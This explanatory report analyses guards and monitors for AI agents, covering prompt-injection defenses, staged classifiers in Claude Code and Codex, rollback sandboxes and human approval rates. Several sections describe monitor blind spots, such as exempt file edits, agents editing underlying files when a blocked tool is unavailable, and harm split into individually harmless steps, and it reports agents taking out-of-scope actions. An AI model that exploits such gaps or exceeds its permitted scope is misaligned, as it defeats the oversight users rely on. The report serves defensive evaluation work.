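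Even a false-alarm rate this low can mean that most alarms are false. Auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small test set drawn from real sessions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the guard also misses 17% of them, about five out of six alarms will be false.

### When one error makes another more likely

A guard's errors are often related, because whatever made one harmless action look suspicious may affect the next one too. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms per task, which is still *nf*, or 0.5 for *f* = 1% and *n* = 50. But the chance that a task gets at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. When it is 1%, those 1% of tasks get 50 false alarms each and the rest get none. Related errors therefore leave most tasks unaffected but can make a few impossible to complete. They also make three blocks in a row much more likely than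 the independence formula predicts.

One false alarm can cause another. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor compares each new stretch of sensor data with a history of stretches it has already accepted. When it wrongly rejects a stretch, it doesn't add it to the history, so later stretches look more unusual. In one test, a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of normal data flagged 14.0%. Setting the threshold from complete histories instead of single stretches brought the rate below 5%.

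*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this method. Suppose a checker scores a run after each step and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so a developer can collect runs that should not trigger one, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only, say, 5% of these runs exceed it. This works however the scores within a run are related. To be 95% confident that the true rate of false alarms is at most 5%, the developer needs at least 59 such runs, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5%. *E-valuator* uses the method to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer, but the same calculation would apply to harm.

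The guarantee holds only if later tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guard based on text similarity raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On replies to new kinds of requests, the same thresholds flagged 7.81% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.94% of the other's.

### Restricting what the agent may do

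Some designs fix in advance what an agent may do, mainly to stop prompt injection. In CaMeL, a model that sees only the user's request writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the program.

Progent keeps a list of permitted tool calls, such as sending a Slack message to Alice, and blocks all others. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver checks whether each change would permit anything new. If it would, somebody has to approve the change. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

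*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested both designs and its own, also called CapLite, on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small.

| Design | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task | Tokens per task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 | 156,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 | 344,000 |
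| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 | 59,000 |

In the first three rows, more protection comes with more tokens and less completed work. CapLite stopped every attack and used fewer tokens than the unguarded agent, but it lost more than half of the work. It uses fixed rules, not a model, to derive permissions from the tools' descriptions, and it lets the agent send or change something only if the user's request names the recipient, amount or other target.

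The designs lose tasks for different reasons. CaMeL often had no program to run; with one model, this happened in up to 68% of episodes. CapLite's agent must commit to every change before it reads any data, and in 43% of its failures on safe tasks, the plan left out a necessary step. Progent's lists, which the agents' own models wrote, were both too strict and too loose. They blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that agents attempted under attack, yet let 676 attacks through.

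Other tests confirm that CaMeL takes much more time and computation. In *ToolFence* (2026), tasks took an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.31 without, because CaMeL repeatedly calls a model to write and correct the program. *AgentSys* (2026) found that agents using CaMeL completed only 29.97% of safe tasks. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL produced 35 times as many output tokens on 17 tasks.

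Checking reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied CaMeL to every agent in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Completion of a set of industrial maintenance tasks fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Stronger models may also benefit less from CaMeL. In a separate test with 949 attack cases, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model tested.

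*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results than Xu and colleagues found. When GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the lists, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with no loss in task completion. The most likely reason for the difference is that a more capable model wrote the lists, although Xu and colleagues found no clear improvement with capability among their own 15 models.

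How much useful work a check blocks also depends on the surrounding agent software. Permission limits in *SkillGuard* (2026) lowered task completion by 6.5% overall, but the loss came entirely from Codex, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI completed as many tasks as they did without the limits.

### Is lost work a price of safety or a fault of calibration?

Wang and colleagues see lost work as largely a consequence of preventing harm, because both depend on how readily a guard intervenes. No guard they tested was among the best at both preventing harm and leaving safe tasks alone. The results of giving guards a camera picture support this view. With a picture, Llama Guard's false alarms at the planning stage fell from 21.67% to 11.71%, but its harm rate rose from 21.18% to 34.11%.

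*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a guard tested on 125 deliberately difficult actions could catch every dangerous one only by also flagging nearly every harmless one. Three reviewers, one told to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to focus on compliance, agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous, so no setting of the guard could satisfy all three.

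On the other view, guards block useful work mostly because developers have set them up or trained them badly. Zheng and colleagues noticed that an early version of StepGuard was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones, so they changed its training to give more weight to whichever kind it was judging worse. Compared with ordinary training, this raised task completion by up to 6.7 points and successful attacks by only 0.3 points. Across two benchmarks, the finished guard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 points.

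A guard in effect gives each action a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through, and lowering it does the opposite. A guard that is better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones can reduce both kinds of error, or reduce one without increasing the other.

Much of the lost work in these tests looks avoidable, because another guard, or the same guard in another position, gave similar protection while losing far less work. Moving Llama Guard from the planning stage to the perception stage removed most of its false alarms with no increase in harm. In the *RoboSafe* tests, the ThinkSafe guard had almost as low a harm rate as RoboSafe (7.56% against 4.78%) and took the same measured time, but the robot completed 24% of safe tasks with ThinkSafe and 89% with RoboSafe.

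Some of the loss occurs after the guard has made the right decision. Reviewers of AgentGuard's 300 guarded runs found that it had prevented bad behaviour in 129, and in 100 of those the agent still did all the harmless work. But 55 runs lost some useful work. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to carry on safely instead of giving up too early.

Blocking attacks can still block useful work when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it hasn't read yet. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, and the agent can't know which tools it will need until it opens the email. A guard that lets text in an email add new steps also lets an attacker's email add them, but without those steps the agent can't finish the job. Having a person approve each new permission stopped every attack in their tests.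 Only 6% of the changes to Progent's lists needed approval, but the agent has to wait for each one.

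## Can the expensive check be kept for a few actions?

Developers can limit how often a slow model runs, just as Progent limits how often a person must approve an action. In staged checking, a fast test examines every action and passes only the doubtful ones to the slow model. Much of what an agent does is plainly harmless, such as listing a folder, so the slow model may rarely have to run.

### What staging saves and what it misses

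Suppose the cheap test takes c<sub>1</sub> seconds, the expensive check takes c<sub>2</sub>, and the cheap test passes on a share p of all actions. Every action waits for the cheap test, and a share p also waits for the expensive check, so the average delay per action is:

c<sub>1</sub> + p·c<sub>2</sub>

If a fast check takes c<sub>1</sub> seconds and passes a fraction p of actions to a slower check that takes c<sub>2</sub> seconds, the average delay is c<sub>1</sub> + p·c<sub>2</sub>. This is less than the delay from running only the slower check on every action whenever c<sub>1</sub> is below (1 − p)·c<sub>2</sub>. For example, Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step and Safety Sentry took 1.57. If a developer ran Llama Guard 3 first and passed 8.5% of actions to Safety Sentry, the average delay would be 0.15 + 0.085 × 1.57 = 0.28 seconds. Most actions would wait 0.15 seconds, and those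 passed to Safety Sentry would wait 1.72.

The expensive check can block only the actions that the faster first test flags. If the first test flags a share d<sub>1</sub> of harmful actions and the expensive check blocks a share d<sub>2</sub> of those, together they block d<sub>1</sub>·d<sub>2</sub>. This share can't exceed d<sub>1</sub>, even if the expensive check blocks every harmful action it receives. Setting the first test to flag actions more readily raises d<sub>1</sub>, but it also raises p and therefore the average delay.

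The two stages' false alarm rates also multiply, which makes wrongly blocked actions rarer. The guard blocks a harmless action only if both stages flag it, so a false alarm in the first stage usually adds only a short wait.

Claude Code's auto mode runs its longer check only on actions that a short first check flags. In the first check, a model instructed to lean toward blocking answers with a single token. In the second, the same model reasons about the same input before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second check can reuse almost all of the cached computation from the first.

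In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms but let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The test set had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

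### Agent-Sentry: a judge for 3% of decisions

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a three-stage guard against prompt injection that tracks where the values in each tool call came from. An account number the user typed is less suspicious than one that first appeared in an email.

A small statistical classifier turns this history into 17 numbers and estimates the probability that the action is malicious. The guard allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For probabilities in between, it looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. If the lookup is inconclusive, a language model compares the action with the user's request. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The first two stages leave the payment in doubt because the account number is new, but the comparison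 can show that the user asked for it.

A judge call takes 1.2 seconds on average, and an average run contains two actions that need a decision, so judging both would take 2.4 seconds. Only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, so judge calls take an average of 0.073 seconds per run. The first two stages add less than 0.01 seconds.

| Configuration | Decisions that reach the judge | Judge's time per run | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
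|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100% | 2.4 s | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Statistical classifier first | 3.1% | 0.073 s | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Pattern rules first | 31.0% | about 0.74 s | 95.3% | 89.3% |

With the statistical classifier, staging removed 97% of the judging time and blocked slightly more attacks than the judge alone. This was possible because Agent-Sentry's first stage can block an action without calling the judge. For the same reason, the guard also stopped nearly twice as many harmless runs (3.6% against 2.0%).

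The savings depend on the agent's job. The judge handled 1.0% of decisions for a banking agent and 15.0% for a shopping agent, which often has to use values from product pages.

Performance also fell on unfamiliar tasks. Sequeira and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of tasks and tested it on another, in which users typically tell the agent to read a file and pay whatever bill it contains. Every value then comes from an untrusted source, as it would in an attack. The guard blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. The pattern rules did better, blocking 95.0% of attacks and allowing 79.1% of harmless runs.

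These results come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show how many tasks a live agent would complete.

### Conversations: Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic also uses staging to screen conversations for dangerous information, such as help with making chemical weapons. This system shows how much computation staging can save, though it doesn't check plans. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports that these increases made the first version less practical to deploy.

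The successor, announced in January 2026, adds about 1% to computing costs when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal values the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic reports that the system lets fewer attacks succeed than any other approach the company has tested.

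This method is hard to use in guards for agents. A probe needs access to the model's internal values, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have. Also, a question about weapons is often recognisable from the conversation, but the danger of deleting the thesis depends on what is on the tape.

### Coding agents: Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's auto mode skips the classifier for tools that only read. It also skips it for edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the two-stage check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

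In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what these exemptions let through. They used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not, such as a request to clean up old files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were project edits that bypassed the classifier. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions overall and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files instead, which needed no approval.

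Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But they do show the limit on staging, because a better classifier could reduce the 70.3% but could not stop any of the exempt edits.

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox as its first stage. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands without review, normally with no network access. If the agent requests an action outside these limits, a second Codex agent, called Auto-review, examines the request. Auto-review receives the user's messages and relevant tool results, and it can run read-only checks.

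*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests.

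| | Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Codex Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the expensive check | Read-only tools, project edits, and calls that pass the one-token test | Everything inside the sandbox |
| Share that reaches the expensive check | 8.5% of harmless calls | 7.2% of all actions |
| False alarms | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 0.9% of reviewed actions that users had approved |
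| Harmful actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates don't show which system is better, because one test used real cases and the other used invented ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of cases in Anthropic's synthetic data-leak tests.

Neither company gives the delay in seconds. Trębacz and colleagues mention that OpenAI monitors this delay. Anthropic says the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per call, and in August 2026 it stopped charging Claude Code users on most plans for those tokens.

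The sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, but not how much it can do there. If the only copy of the thesis is in the folder Codex may edit, the agent can delete it without triggering a review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the reviewer sees only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. It also advises against broad exceptions, such as letting every Python command run outside the sandbox, because they often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

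### Checking while the agent carries on

If a guard checks one action while the agent's model prepares the next, the user waits only for the part of the check that runs longer than the agent's step. Safety Sentry's check took 1.57 seconds and the agent in its tests took 3.75 seconds per step, so the check would add no delay. TRIAD's first check took roughly four seconds and its agent's steps took 1.88 seconds, so the check would add about two seconds.

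However, the action then runs before the verdict arrives. Once the agent has sent money or a message, a verdict even one second later is too late to stop it.

The software can delay some irreversible actions instead. It can queue outgoing emails, tell the agent that they are waiting, and send them after the check has finished. This doesn't work if the agent needs a reply or a payment confirmation number before it can continue.

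Checking less often saves computation as well as waiting. Suppose again that a guard reads 2,000 tokens of fixed text and a trace that grows by 1,000 tokens per step. Over 20 steps, without a cache:

| When the guard reads the trace | Tokens read | Actions that may follow a harmful first step before the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 250,000 | 0 |
| After every fifth step | 58,000 | 4 |
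| Once, at the end | 22,000 | 19 |

A check at the end can also detect harm that becomes clear only when the guard reviews several steps together. Claude Code has such a check for work that one agent delegates to another. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and attaches a warning if it finds a problem. The actions have already happened by then, so the check can only help prevent later harm.

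### Running a command first and undoing it if necessary

A guard that reads only the text of a command can't always predict what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains under the name "clean". In one project it removes temporary files that the agent can easily recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history.

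The Caper system runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, and records what the command does there. The agent doesn't see the output yet. A model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

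The report lists changed files, attempted network connections, output, and reads of passwords or other protected data. For one command, the report was 3.4 kilobytes and the full record was 165 kilobytes. The model would have much more to read at every step if it were given the full record.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six other systems on 682 tasks in which a natural way of doing the job causes harm. With Caper, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. In a second test, they hid the damage inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of those tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Giving the model predicted effects instead of observed ones reduced harm but not false alarms.

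An allowed command runs only once, so the overhead comes from the snapshot, the recording and the model's verdict. If a snapshot takes s seconds, restoring one takes r, and the guard blocks a share b of commands, rollback adds s + b·r seconds per command on average. Most commands are harmless, so snapshot time matters far more than restore time. The model also can't start its verdict until the command finishes, because it judges the command's effects.

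Rollback undoes only what happens inside the container. It can't recall an email, reverse a bank transfer or restore a record in an outside database. Caper therefore blocks outgoing connections and reports each attempt. This prevents unwanted messages, but an agent whose job is to send messages needs another kind of check.

A command can also leave something harmful for later, such as a script that will run the next time someone installs the program. Caper's instructions tell the model to look for this, but the model decides before the harm occurs.

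### How carefully do people review requests?

Asking a person is the most expensive stage in most systems, and evidence suggests it often adds little protection. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and approving the request did no damage.

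| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) |
| Blocked by testers but not by auto mode | 6 |
| Blocked by auto mode but not by testers | 800 |

Using both auto mode and the testers' decisions would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

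The testers were working in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. However, its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

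People seem to give more thought to one question about a whole plan than to separate questions about its steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of them probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

Auto-review also saves a lot of time. If a person needs ten seconds per request, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example take two hours, while the three that remain when Auto-review is used take half a minute.

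A person can stop a payment or message before it goes out, and may know things that no model can find out, such as whose files the request was about. But a person who sees only `make clean` can't tell what it will do, and neither can a guard that reads only the command. There may also be no one available at night. When Claude Code runs unattended and the classifier keeps blocking its actions, it ends the process instead of waiting for an answer.

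Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the study if people check a few important actions more carefully than a long series of routine ones.

### Can a cheap test recognise risk in advance?

Staging depends on a lightweight test that rarely passes harmful actions. In its favor, Codex's sandbox handled 93% of actions and Agent-Sentry's classifier decided 96% without a judge, so most actions seem easy to classify. The dispute is about whether the harmful ones are among the few that look doubtful.

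A more expensive check also fails when the information it needs is missing. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. Their guards approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to stronger models, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

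The reason was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. For example, the agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told it that. When one sentence about the permitted scope was added, the miss rate on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. When the agents had this sentence from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

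A sentence like that takes almost no computing time and seems to help more than a better judge. However, Yang and colleagues derived theirs from the benchmark's answer key. A real user would have to think of the restriction before the agent starts.

Staged guards have a harder time catching harm that builds up over individually harmless steps. Suppose an agent may make purchases of up to $25 without review, and it buys thirty items at $20 each. Every purchase passes the first-stage test, so the expensive check never runs, even though the agent has spent $600. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic holds that its classifier can't reasonably be expected to catch deliberate chains of individually harmless steps.

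A guard can detect some of these harms by keeping a running total and calling the judge once spending passes, say, $100. This takes only one addition per purchase, but somebody has to decide in advance what to count.

Random audits don't need that foresight. If the guard also sends a share q of the actions that pass the cheap test to a judge that reads the whole trace, the average delay becomes:

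c<sub>1</sub> + (p + q(1 − p))·c<sub>2</sub>

With the figures from the first example and q = 5%, audits add about 0.07 seconds per action if reading the trace doesn't slow the judge down. A harm spread over 20 steps then has a 64% chance of being audited at least once, but the audit may come near the end, and the judge still has to recognise the pattern. A one-step harm has only a 5% chance of being audited.

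It may be easier to choose which actions to check by the damage they could do than by the likelihood of a failure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates risk into these two parts. Estimating the likelihood requires judgement about the particular action, while the possible damage depends largely on the tool's permissions.

If a judge call costs one cent and catches 90% of harmful actions, then, ignoring false alarms, it is worth making whenever the probability of harm multiplied by the damage is more than about 1.1 cents. For a $1,000 payment, that means any probability above one in 90,000. No first stage described here can distinguish risks nearly that small, so it makes sense to send every such payment to the judge.

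This policy works if payments go through their own tool. A general-purpose shell can make payments, send messages and delete files, so the guard can't tell much from the shell's permissions about what the next command could do. But if the developer cuts off the shell's network access, anything that leaves the computer has to go through a separate tool. The guard can then check every call to that tool and let commands inside the sandbox run without delay.
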